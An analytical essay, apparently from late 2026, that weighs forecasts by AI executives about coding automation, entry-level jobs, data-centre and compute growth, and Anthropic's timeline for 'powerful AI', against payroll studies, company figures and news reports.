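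They measure the bottleneck with the elasticity of substitution, which expresses how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. At zero, extra code is worthless without extra human effort to go with it. They estimate 0.25, which is close to that extreme. A simplified version of one stage, in which code and human effort count equally, looks like this:

Y = (½A^−3 + ½H^−3)^(−1/3)

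A is the amount of code coming in, H is the human effort at the next stage and Y is what comes out, with all three equal to 1 before AI. (The exponent of −3 gives an elasticity of 0.25.) If A rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, Y rises to 1.24. If A rises without limit, Y stops at 1.26, so almost all the benefit of faster coding arrives before the amount of code triples. The full model has several such stages in a row, and agents help with some of the later ones, but the same pattern holds. If AI went from writing 90% of code to writing "essentially all" of it, output would rise very little. It would rise a great deal if agents could also review the code and make the design decisions, which Amodei left to the programmer.

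Even the 30% may overstate what users have gained. New apps have multiplied since mid-2025 on the Apple App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and more slowly on Google Play. Demirer and colleagues examined four marketplaces and found no increase on any of them in total use of new apps during the apps' first three months. A growing share of new apps attracted almost no users. However, the data don't cover software that companies write for their own use, such as a small tool that saves one department an hour a day.

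He and colleagues studied one such company using its internal records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI. To account for changes that affected everyone, they used developers who hadn't started yet or never did as a comparison group.

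The company hit its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. Part of that rise would have happened anyway, so He and colleagues' main estimate is that AI itself raised the number by 46%. Two stricter methods give only 14% and 18%, and neither result is statistically firm. The engineers don't seem to have inflated the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. But the company's spending on one coding tool, Claude Code, also rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and the number of pull requests each reviewer had to handle doubled.

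The reviewers coped mainly by reviewing less. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human commented fell from 39% to 21%. AI now reviews 84% of pull requests. The share of changes the company has had to undo has not risen so far, so the lighter checking may be harmless, but faults may also take longer to surface than the study lasted. If no such faults appear, the company will have avoided the bottleneck that Demirer and colleagues describe, and output elsewhere could start to catch up with code.

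### Zuckerberg's mid-level engineer

In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the podcaster Joe Rogan that "probably in 2025" Meta and its competitors would have an AI that could "effectively be a sort of mid-level engineer" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2025). This is a bolder claim than Amodei's because a mid-level engineer does more than write code. Companies expect one to take a loosely described job lasting days and finish it with little supervision.

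No model did that reliably in 2025. Even Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, had an 80% time horizon of less than half an hour. He and colleagues also found that AI helped mostly with newer code. It raised output by 44% in projects begun since 2022 but by 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from zero, and much of a mid-level engineer's work is on old code. Zuckerberg was more accurate about the direction of change. The share of AI-authored code changes at the company rose fastest after the release of Opus 4.5, so the change he expected during 2025 was beginning as the year ended.

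### Half of all entry-level office jobs

Amodei's second forecast assumes that AI will soon be able to do the tasks that people still do better. On 28 May 2025 Axios paraphrased his warning that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% "in the next one to five years", meaning between May 2026 and May 2030. He was more definite that companies would switch from AI that helps staff to AI that does the job, in "as little as a couple of years or less". He also hoped the warning would prompt governments to act, so a milder outcome might be partly due to their response.

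US unemployment has since fallen, from 4.5% in November 2025 to 4.0% in November 2026, according to ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. job market stalls in November as economy loses 6,000 jobs* (2026). In July, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. Fortune (2026) saw this as in sharp tension with Amodei's warning, which he had repeated in a January essay. But both could be right, because McCrory was describing the present and Amodei was forecasting the next few years.

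The low unemployment rate makes the job market look a little better than it is. IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* reports that the labour force, the people who have a job or are looking for one, shrank by 1.04 million in a year. Someone who gives up looking no longer counts as unemployed. Another 5.5 million people outside the labour force said in November that they wanted a job. Adding all of them to the 6.9 million unemployed would give a rate of 7%, still well below 10%. Many of those 5.5 million were out of the labour force long before ChatGPT.

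Office employment has not collapsed either. Finance has lost 129,000 jobs since May 2025, according to REBusinessOnline's *U.S. Employment Falls Well Short of Forecasts, 6,000 Jobs Lost in November*, but employment in information and in professional and business services barely changed in November. AI may even be supporting total employment for now, as Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November as unemployment rate falls* (2026) links some of this year's growth in construction and factory work to the building of data centres.

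### The young workers

National totals could easily hide problems among people starting their careers, who are a small part of the workforce. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) provide the most detailed evidence about these workers in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. They used records from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do, divided them into five groups and tracked employment in each group by age.

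Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the other three groups it grew 10%. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the other groups. That gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, and across all ages employment in the most exposed group has grown by about 4%.

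Firms have cut junior jobs mostly by not hiring rather than by dismissing people. The losses are in work where people use AI to do tasks outright, while employment is flat or rising where they use it mainly as an aid. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at the written knowledge that graduates bring from university and worse at what people learn on the job. This pattern of job losses is roughly what the early stages of Amodei's forecast would look like.

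Other economists blame remote work. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), David Deming of Harvard puts the start of the decline in junior hiring about six months before ChatGPT's release, which is hard to explain if AI is the cause. OPB also describes a Federal Reserve Bank of New York analysis that found companies are less willing to hire recent graduates into jobs that people can do remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in young graduates' unemployment. A plausible reason for this reluctance is that remote work makes junior staff more expensive to train, as shown in research by Emanuel and colleagues cited in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026).

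Remote work can't easily explain everything Brynjolfsson and colleagues found. The gap remains when they control for remote work. By November 2022, young people in exposed occupations were back to about their pre-pandemic position relative to their peers, and the gap has kept widening through mid-2026, years after offices sent people home. It also isn't obvious why remote work would hurt junior workers only where AI automates tasks.

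But Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause, and some of their results count against it. The gap shrinks when they account for how much education an occupation requires, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. They add in their accompanying summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, that the estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how they set up the calculation.

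Two other findings suggest that something besides AI is affecting young graduates' employment. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*, unemployment has risen over the past three years among young people without degrees as well as among young graduates, though those without degrees are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that employers surveyed last spring planned to hire 5.6% more new graduates from the class of 2026, after planning a 2.4% cut in the autumn. Employers would probably not have raised their hiring plans if they expected to do without half their junior staff.

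AI probably caused part of the 19% gap, but nobody yet knows how much. Even if it caused all of the gap, the damage would be well below the forecast.

### What can be judged before 2030

The two parts of the jobs forecast, the loss of half of all entry-level office jobs and unemployment of 10% to 20%, are hard to reconcile at the upper end. With a labour force of 170.5 million, 10% unemployment would mean about 10 million more people out of work than now. Even if nobody who lost an entry-level office job found another job, reaching 10% this way would require about 20 million such jobs to begin with, or 12% of the labour force, which is imaginable. Reaching 20% would require 54 million, almost a third of the labour force. For unemployment to rise that high, AI would therefore have to displace many experienced or manual workers too, or set off a general recession.

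The longer unemployment stays flat, the faster it would have to rise to reach 10% by May 2030. Starting from November 2026, the number of unemployed people would have to grow by about 240,000 a month. If the rate is still near 4% at the end of 2028, the required increase will be about 600,000 a month. Economies sometimes lose jobs that fast in a crisis, so a late surge is possible, but an ordinary recession could cause one without AI. Job losses mainly in occupations exposed to AI would be better evidence for Amodei's forecast.

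For entry-level jobs, the best available gauge is the gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure, which they now update every month. It widened by four percentage points in the 11 months to June 2026, and at that rate it would reach about 36% by May 2030. The gap is a comparison with other young workers rather than a count of jobs lost, so if anything it overstates job losses, and 36% is still short of the forecast half. For the forecast to come true, the gap would have to widen faster. Early signs of that would be a similar gap among workers in their thirties, or firms starting to dismiss people instead of just not hiring them. If neither has happened by the end of 2027, the loss of half of entry-level jobs by 2030 will look very unlikely.

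Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, made a much shorter-term forecast. In February 2026 he told the *Financial Times* that AI would fully automate most of the tasks of people who work at a computer, such as lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketers, within 12 to 18 months. That means between February and August 2027. This was his own prediction, and it concerns tasks rather than jobs, so low unemployment in August 2027 would not disprove it.

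Whether his forecast comes true depends on what he meant by "fully". If he meant that AI can produce work as good as a professional's when given a clear assignment, OpenAI's GDPval scores suggest that this has largely happened. But the forecast will almost certainly not come true on time if it means that nobody will need to set the assignment or check the result. AI has taken over more of programming than of any other office work, and in April 2026 people at the company that He and colleagues studied were still reviewing two thirds of the code changes.

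## How fast computing power will grow

Much of AI's recent progress came from training and running models on more computing power, and most forecasts assume the supply will keep growing quickly. Companies usually describe their plans by how much electrical power their data centres will be able to draw, measured in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A data centre can take a year or two to build, so these plans are forecasts too. A company that orders capacity for 2028 has to guess what its models will be able to do by then and what customers will pay for them.

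### What the companies said they would build

In *Abundant Intelligence*, a September 2025 blog post, Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted "a factory that can produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week". He expected reaching that rate to take years and gave no date. Roytburg (2025) compared the power demand from OpenAI's plans that month to that of New York City and San Diego combined, in *Sam Altman's AI empire will devour as much power as New York*. The plans then amounted to 20 GW, according to *OpenAI partners with Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and more*. In October Altman raised the figure to 30 GW, at an estimated cost of $1.4 trillion (Storyboard18's *Sam Altman unveils $1.4 trillion AI expansion plan*).

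A gigawatt then cost more than $40 billion to build, so one a week would cost over $2 trillion a year. Altman said the cost could eventually halve but didn't explain how. CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026) says OpenAI expects $350 billion in revenue in 2030. Even at half the price, a gigawatt a week would cost about three times that much a year. Unless other companies pay for most of it, a gigawatt a week is a goal for the 2030s at the earliest.

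OpenAI's planned spending to 2030 is smaller than Altman's vision, but it has grown. In February 2026 the company told investors it would spend about $600 billion on computing power by 2030. A presentation it prepared in July for a computing deal put the figure at $856 billion, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026). Stan warns that the July figure also covers "infrastructure", so part of the 43% rise may come from counting more things. The February figures also depended on what was counted, as internal documents gave $665 billion for training and running models (The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*). OpenAI also began to sound more cautious. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote that July in *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) that the objective "is not to build the most infrastructure".

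Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) estimated that AI in the United States would need at least 50 GW of electric power by 2028. Anthropic based this partly on its expectation that a single training run would use a 2 GW data centre in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028. A handful of companies with runs of that size would together need 20 to 25 GW, and many experts expected that serving customers would take at least as much again. The outside estimates Anthropic looked at varied widely. A 2023 forecast had AI using 14 to 19 GW worldwide in 2028, while RAND projected 117 GW.

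In February 2026 Amodei gave Patel worldwide estimates that he said he was working out in his head. He thought the industry was building 10 to 15 GW of computing power that year and that this would roughly triple annually, to 30 or 40 GW in 2027, perhaps 100 GW in 2028 and perhaps 300 GW in 2029. He put the cost of a gigawatt at $10 billion to $15 billion a year, which makes the 2029 total $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion. He didn't expect the tripling to continue indefinitely, because even on his optimistic view the economy would grow by only 10 or 20% a year.

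### Why forecasters care about computing power

With more computing power, or compute, a company can train larger models, train them for longer, and test more research ideas. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports an estimate from spring 2026 that AI had made Anthropic's researchers about 1.6 times as productive. He thinks this would make progress only about 1.2 times as fast, since researchers also need compute for their experiments. Once a model is trained, more compute lets a company run more copies of it for customers or to help with research.

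Amodei describes the returns as logarithmic, so each tripling of compute yields about the same improvement. A company needs to keep tripling its compute to make steady progress from this source. If growth slowed from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, the yearly improvement from compute would fall to 37% of what it was (ln 1.5 / ln 3). Better algorithms could make up some of the loss. A forecaster who extends the trend of the past few years is therefore assuming that spending will keep multiplying too.

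Differences in compute do not always explain why one model is more capable than another. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model) for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which came out about six months earlier. GPT-5 was still better because OpenAI got more out of the reinforcement learning that follows the first stage of training. METR found that training compute did not cause Anthropic's speed-up, although Todd had earlier suspected that Claude Mythos Preview was ahead because of an unusually large training run.

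### From one gigawatt to a training run

Gigawatts measure electricity rather than computation, so it helps to convert one into the other. The training compute C of a single run is:

C = N × p × u × T

N is the number of accelerators (the specialised chips that train and run AI), p is how many operations each could do per second at full speed, u is the fraction of that speed they achieve in practice, and T is the length of the run in seconds.

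A real site gives a rough value for N. Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre that Anthropic rents, has 220,000 Nvidia chips on just over 300 megawatts, according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Could Match Google's 27-Year Data Center Buildout In 18 Months*. That is about 1.36 kilowatts per chip if the 300 megawatts include cooling and networking, so a gigawatt would power about 730,000 chips. Assume that each is similar to Nvidia's H100, which can do about 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Assume also that the chips achieve 40% of this speed and that all of them work on one run for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Then:

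C = 730,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP

This figure is more than 100 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 and about five times its estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. It could easily be off by a factor of two or three. It may be too low because newer chips do more operations per watt and can work at lower precision, or too high because a company rarely gives a whole site to one run. On the same assumptions, the 5 GW run that Anthropic expects in 2028 would use about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP.

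Todd reckons that one H100 can do the work of about ten people with GPT-5's abilities, so the 730,000 H100s powered by the same gigawatt could run enough copies to do the work of about 7 million.

### How the plans compare with what exists

No operating data centre is yet large enough for the training runs Anthropic forecast. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked SpaceX's Colossus 2 as the largest working AI data centre, at about 946 MW. A 2 GW run in 2027 would need a site about twice as large, and a 5 GW run in 2028 one about five times as large. OpenAI leased a 10 GW campus in August 2026 (Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*), but building the campus and connecting it to power will take much longer than signing the lease.

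The evidence for Amodei's growth rate is better at individual companies. OpenAI expected to end 2025 with about 2.4 GW, up from 0.23 GW at the start of 2024, according to The Information. That is a tenfold rise in two years, or slightly more than threefold a year. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, plans to grow even faster. Elon Musk said it could add 10 GW during 2027 and end the year with about 13 GW (RBC-Ukraine's *SpaceX за 18 місяців побудує стільки ж ШІ-дата-центрів, скільки Google*). SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, considers this achievable, though it found only 3.6 GW under construction. If SpaceX succeeds, it will supply a quarter to a third of the capacity that Amodei expects the industry to build in 2027.

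Nvidia's sales indicate how much the industry is spending. It sold $107.6 billion of data-centre equipment in the quarter that ended on 25 October, 110% more than a year earlier, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026). A complete gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs $40 billion to $50 billion. If Nvidia received all of that money, its sales at this rate would equip 9 to 11 GW a year. It receives only part of it, and Google also sells and uses its own chips, so the total is higher, and Amodei's figure of 10 to 15 GW for 2026 looks about right or a little low. His growth rate looks too high, because Nvidia's sales roughly doubled in a year rather than tripled.

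OpenAI's spending plan implies slower growth as well. At Amodei's price of $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt per year, $856 billion would pay for 57 to 86 gigawatt-years between 2026 and 2030 (a gigawatt-year is one gigawatt for one year). If OpenAI starts with 2.4 GW and its capacity multiplies by g each year, it will use this many gigawatt-years in five years:

2.4 × (g^5 − 1) / ln g

The result is 57 when g is about 1.7 and 86 when g is about 1.9. The budget therefore fits a company that nearly doubles its capacity each year and reaches between 30 and 60 GW at the end of 2030. Tripling capacity every year would take about 530 gigawatt-years and cost at least $5 trillion. Cheaper computing and partners' money could stretch the budget, but probably not sixfold. If OpenAI's plan is typical, Amodei's forecast may hold for 2027, but 300 GW in 2029 is very unlikely.

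### Power and memory

Anthropic's 2025 report stated that the United States was not on track to meet the report's estimate for 2028, mainly because of electricity. A gigawatt-scale data centre could take up to two years to build, so one opening in 2028 would need its permits by 2026. Connecting a new power plant to the grid typically takes four to six years, and new transmission lines have averaged more than ten. Transformers and circuit breakers from American factories can take about three years to arrive. The United States added several dozen gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024. Building 300 GW of data centres in one year would require far more than that, even if half of them were abroad.

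SpaceX has built much faster than this, finishing one expansion of Colossus 2 in about five months. But SemiAnalysis estimates that Colossus 2 could be more than 300 megawatts short of the power it needs. SpaceX relies on gas turbines that have angered people who live nearby, and the authorities have ordered it to retire its last temporary turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, by July 2027.

Opposition to data centres has since become a national political issue. Several Democrats campaigned on tighter scrutiny of them in the November 2026 midterm elections, including the next governor of Texas, where data centres are spreading unusually fast. The Indian Express' *OpenAI to press ahead with data-center expansion despite midterm sweep* reports that the Democrats' victory wiped about $2.5 trillion off the US stock market in a day. Friar told CNBC the next day that OpenAI would keep building. As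 part of a campaign to win over local communities, the company also promised to stop using non-disclosure agreements with public officials when discussing new sites. It's too early to know how many projects new rules will delay, but forecasts that consider only engineering problems now leave out a serious risk.

Memory chips are another constraint. Without fast memory beside its processor, an accelerator spends much of its time waiting for data. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, and it attributed most of the increase to memory for the coming years (Libnanews' *Nvidia*). Reserving so much so far ahead suggests that Nvidia does not expect memory to be plentiful.

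### Buying for the right growth a year too early

Amodei gave Patel an example of how a company could be right about AI and still go bankrupt. Anthropic began 2026 with revenue of about $10 billion a year, after growing roughly tenfold annually. If that continued, revenue would reach $100 billion a year at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Data centres take a year or two to build or reserve, so Anthropic would have to order in advance. If it ordered $1 trillion of computing a year on five-year contracts starting at the end of 2027, it would owe $5 trillion.

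If revenue grows fivefold a year instead, it reaches $250 billion, a quarter of the annual bill. If the tenfold growth resumes after a one-year delay, revenue at the end of 2027 is only $100 billion, a tenth of the bill. Amodei said that even $800 billion in revenue wouldn't save the company.

More generally, when revenue multiplies by g each year, a one-year delay leaves a company with 1/g of the revenue it planned for. A company that expected its revenue to double would have half, and might survive by borrowing. The faster a company expects to grow, the riskier it is to buy enough computing power for that growth. Amodei therefore buys enough for strong growth but not for tenfold growth.

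Patel objected that someone who really expected "a country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years would buy far more computing power, and that Amodei's caution would suit someone who thought it was ten years away. Amodei replied that the whole industry would be spending trillions of dollars a year by 2028 or 2029, and predicted trillions in AI revenue before 2030. His bankruptcy argument is a good answer for a single company. It also means outsiders can't easily infer a company's timelines from its orders, because a company that is cautious about money may buy the same amount as one that doubts the technology.

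OpenAI is already spending money well before it earns it. It expects $840 billion in total revenue by the end of 2030, slightly less than the $856 billion it plans to spend on computing and infrastructure alone. CNA reported in September that OpenAI was on track to use up by 2028 the $122 billion it had raised in March. The table shows how OpenAI's forecasts of its cash burn, the amount by which spending exceeds income, have changed. The first three rows come from The Decoder and the last from The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026).

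| When OpenAI made the forecast | Cash burn in 2026 | Cash burn in 2027 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | $8 billion | $20 billion | $28 billion |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $17 billion | $35 billion | $52 billion |
| Early 2026 | $25 billion | $57 billion | $82 billion |
| About December 2026 | $45 billion | $40 billion | $85 billion |

OpenAI's latest forecast raises expected spending for 2026 by 80% but barely changes the two-year total, so the company mostly expects to spend the money sooner. The earlier spending still makes OpenAI more dependent on investors in the next few months.

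Some smaller companies may already have made the mistake Amodei described. Brokers in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* describe AI start-ups that seem to have rented more servers than they can use. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden oversupply in late November. According to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* (2026), which relays that report, an executive at one company saw multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips fall by 30 to 40% in a few weeks. The hourly price of one popular chip, the B200, fell less, by 8.8% between 8 and 24 November. At a trading event for computing contracts, 59% of attendees wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy.

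These reports conflict with what Nvidia told investors on 17 November, which was that customers were renewing contracts for older chips at up to twice the original rent and that rents for a newer chip had risen by more than 60% since its launch. Both can be accurate, since the renewals built up over months and rents fell within weeks. Part of the oversupply may come from US restrictions on Chinese companies' remote use of chips in Southeast Asia, which Parekh thinks could free capacity for American developers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says the world has built far too little computing power, though he is also trying to raise money to build more. A few weeks of lower prices can't show whether he is right. If rents keep falling through the spring, lenders will probably demand more proof of revenue before they finance the sites planned for 2028.

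Lower demand wouldn't immediately slow research. Amodei explained that a company buys its computing first and then divides it, perhaps half for training and half for customers. If customers use less than expected, researchers can use what is left. Weak demand in 2027 could therefore lead to larger training runs that year and much smaller orders for 2029. Anthropic can also cancel its contract with SpaceX at 90 days' notice after an initial period, which gives it some protection if demand falls.

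### What Chinese developers expect with fewer chips

At a meeting in Beijing in January 2026, a moderator asked leading Chinese researchers how likely it was that a Chinese team would be the world's most advanced AI company in three to five years. Justin Lin (Lin Junyang), technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, answered 20% and called that "already very optimistic", according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Liu's *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals* and Business Today's *Alibaba's Qwen chief explains why US export controls give America edge* (2026) report that he said less than 20%.

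His main reason was compute. He thought the United States might have 10 to 100 times as much as China, and that American companies used a large share of it for research on the next generation of models. Alibaba's team used most of theirs just to serve customers. If compute triples every year, a tenfold gap equals about two years of growth and a hundredfold gap about four. Greater efficiency can make up some of the gap. Yang Zhilin, founder of Moonshot AI, said at the same meeting that a new training method had doubled what his company's models learned from a given amount of text, which would equal about eight months of growth at that rate.

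Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu, warned that the gap with American models might still be widening. He said China's success with open models makes it look closer than it is, because the best American models are closed. But Yao Shunyu of Tencent, who used to work at OpenAI, thought the probability of a Chinese lead was "actually quite high", citing China's electricity and its record of quickly copying and improving inventions. He named conditions, the first being whether China could build its own lithography machines, which print the circuits on advanced chips.

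These speakers had a different incentive from American executives. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) reports one analyst's suggestion that they were lobbying Beijing to let them buy powerful Nvidia chips, which would have given them a reason to exaggerate the shortage. Nvidia's accounts still support their claim that the gap is widening. In the quarter to October, the company shipped $2.4 billion of data-centre products to China, about 2% of its data-centre sales, and in its next forecast it assumes no sales of data-centre computing chips there. Those figures exclude Chinese-made chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, but the new US restrictions limit those rentals too.

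China has far fewer problems with electricity. It added more than 400 GW of generating capacity in 2024, and construction permits there typically take three to six months, according to Anthropic's report. If Chinese factories learn to make advanced chips in large numbers, China could probably power them sooner than the United States could. Yao, the optimist, and Lin, the pessimist, therefore disagree mostly about whether the factories will learn to do this within five years, and neither gave a date.

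## Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027

In March 2025, Anthropic wrote that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, wrote in November 2025 that he knew of no other AI company with an official timeline for AGI. He gave Anthropic's about a 6% chance of coming true.

### How "could" became "expect"

Dario Amodei's earlier forecast was much more modest. In August 2023 he told Patel that within two or three years a model might pass for a "generally well educated human" in an hour's conversation. He thought such a model might still be unable to take over AI research or change the economy much. Research depends on the best thousand experts, so a system that beats the average person at everything may add little, and companies need time to fit a new tool into their work. In their early 2026 interview, *Dario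 Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel agreed that the forecast had come true but was unsatisfied, because he had imagined that such a system would automate much of white-collar work.

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei introduced the term "powerful AI" for a far more capable kind of AI, which he wrote could come as early as 2026 or take much longer. In February 2025 he said it could arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would almost certainly arrive by 2030.

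Anthropic stated the forecast firmly a month later, in the post announcing its advice to the White House science office. It wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", and credited this to Amodei's essay, which had made a much weaker claim. In the advice itself, Anthropic (2025) wrote only that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Greenblatt pointed out the mismatch in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. He also noted that the submission said powerful AI would be built during the current administration, which ends in January 2029, and took that to imply a probability of perhaps 80% by then. For early 2027, he assumed Anthropic meant about 50%, because some of its wording suggested a higher probability and some suggested about 25%.

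Amodei hedged again in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026. He wrote that powerful AI could be one to two years away or considerably further. He saw "a decent chance" of the shorter timeline and "a very strong chance" that powerful AI would arrive in the next few years. Fortune (2026) reported the early end of this range, "as soon as the next one to two years".

Amodei told Patel he was 90% confident of powerful AI within ten years, and had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to two years, or maybe one to three. If the chance is the same every year, even odds within three years means 21% in the first year (1 − 0.5^(1/3)), and even odds within two years means 29%. So a year after Anthropic wrote that it expected powerful AI by early 2027, Amodei was giving that a chance of roughly 20 to 30%. But later in the same conversation, he described his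 hunch as 2026 or maybe 2027, and said he wouldn't be surprised to be off by a year or two.

Amodei's essays since then have dealt more with how to respond to powerful AI than with when it will arrive. In June 2026 he wrote that "the risks are clearly here" and that AI now needed binding regulation. He gives a date in his September essay, but it is for a narrower danger, a swarm of agents taking over the internet.

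### What powerful AI has to be able to do

In January, Amodei repeated all six parts of the definition. Systems in late 2026 come close to meeting some parts but not others.

The model must be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics and writing. Amodei's examples are proving unsolved theorems, building difficult software from scratch and writing extremely good novels. AI can now sometimes do the first two. Several systems got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026, a year after the best models had all failed the hardest problem. By that summer, agents had also found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and proof-checking software had confirmed them. Some observers still doubted that an agent could explain such a result well enough to write the paper alone. Mathematics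 is also unusually easy to check. In METR's November tests, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which doesn't fit a system that is smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields.

Powerful AI must be able to use everything a remote worker can, including a mouse, a keyboard, video and the internet, with more skill than the most capable humans. Models have had this access for a while, but their skill has lagged. Amodei told Patel that scores on OSWorld, a test of routine tasks on a desktop computer, had risen from about 15% to between 65 and 70% in 15 months. He said unreliable computer use was one of the things holding back deployment. Scores have probably risen further since, but even a perfect score on routine tasks would not show that a model is more skilled than the most capable humans.

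The model must complete tasks lasting hours, days or weeks on its own, asking questions when it needs to, "in the way a smart employee would". Greenblatt noted that these durations could refer to how long the model runs or how long a person would need. On either reading, agents now manage tasks lasting days at best. METR measured a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours in March, and Benjamin Todd's November estimate was 30 to 40 hours. In OpenAI's own research, agents finished only 35% of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

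The fourth part makes the forecast easier to meet because it requires powerful AI only to be able to operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, not to have a body. Slow progress in robotics would therefore not prove Amodei wrong.

The computing power used to train the model must also be able to run millions of copies of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. This part of the forecast is probably the closest to being true. Todd estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre could run about 7 million GPT-5-level workers, and the largest working site has almost that much power. Newer models may need more computing power per copy, which would lower the number. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours to complete a software package that would have taken engineers two to 17 weeks. If the engineers worked 40 hours a week, the model was between 6 and 49 times as fast.

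Finally, the copies must be able to work separately or together, as colleagues do. If an agent usually fails at a task, most of a million copies will fail too, so running that many helps little unless someone can easily check the answers and keep the good ones.

Amodei also told Patel that AI companies were not "basically at AGI", and that everyone in Washington would know if a "country of geniuses in a data center" existed. By that informal test, the "country of geniuses" had not arrived by December 2026.

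### The argument from smooth scaling

Amodei has held the same theory since 2017, when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He argued that clever techniques matter much less than a few basic ingredients, including the amount of computing power, the quantity, quality and breadth of data, the length of training, and a training goal that can be scaled up with them. He and Anthropic's other founders were among the first to show that models improve predictably as computing power, data and training time increase. He now sees the same pattern in reinforcement learning, first on mathematics contests and then on a wide variety of tasks.

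In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei recalls that AI struggled with primary-school arithmetic three years earlier, but some of the best engineers he knew were now handing over almost all their coding to it. If the trend continues, he argues, AI can't be more than a few years from beating people at essentially everything. He thinks it could happen even sooner, because AI has begun to speed up the work of building AI. When he talked to Patel, he estimated this speedup at 15 to 20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier.

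Patel raised an objection drawn from the views of Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. A system that learned as people do would not need billions of dollars of special training to use a spreadsheet, so the companies may be scaling up the wrong thing. Amodei admitted that there is a real puzzle, since models are trained on trillions of words, far more than people ever read. But he thinks it probably doesn't matter. The first GPT model learned from a narrow set of stories and was poor at anything else, while its successor generalised because it learned from a wide range of internet text. He expects reinforcement learning to generalise in the same way as companies train models on more kinds of tasks, so they would not have to teach a model every office program separately.

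I think this is a good argument that AI will keep improving and a weak one for any particular year.

A smooth curve shows which way a score is heading, but forecasting a date also requires knowing what score counts as Nobel level, and nobody has measured that. Amodei made a similar point in 2023, telling Patel he was "skeptical of any kind of precise mathematical or exponential prediction". He had also been surprised by how wide the range of human ability was, with models entering it at different times for different skills. If powerful AI has to beat people in most fields, its arrival date depends on the fields where models improve more slowly.

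### The uncertainties Amodei names

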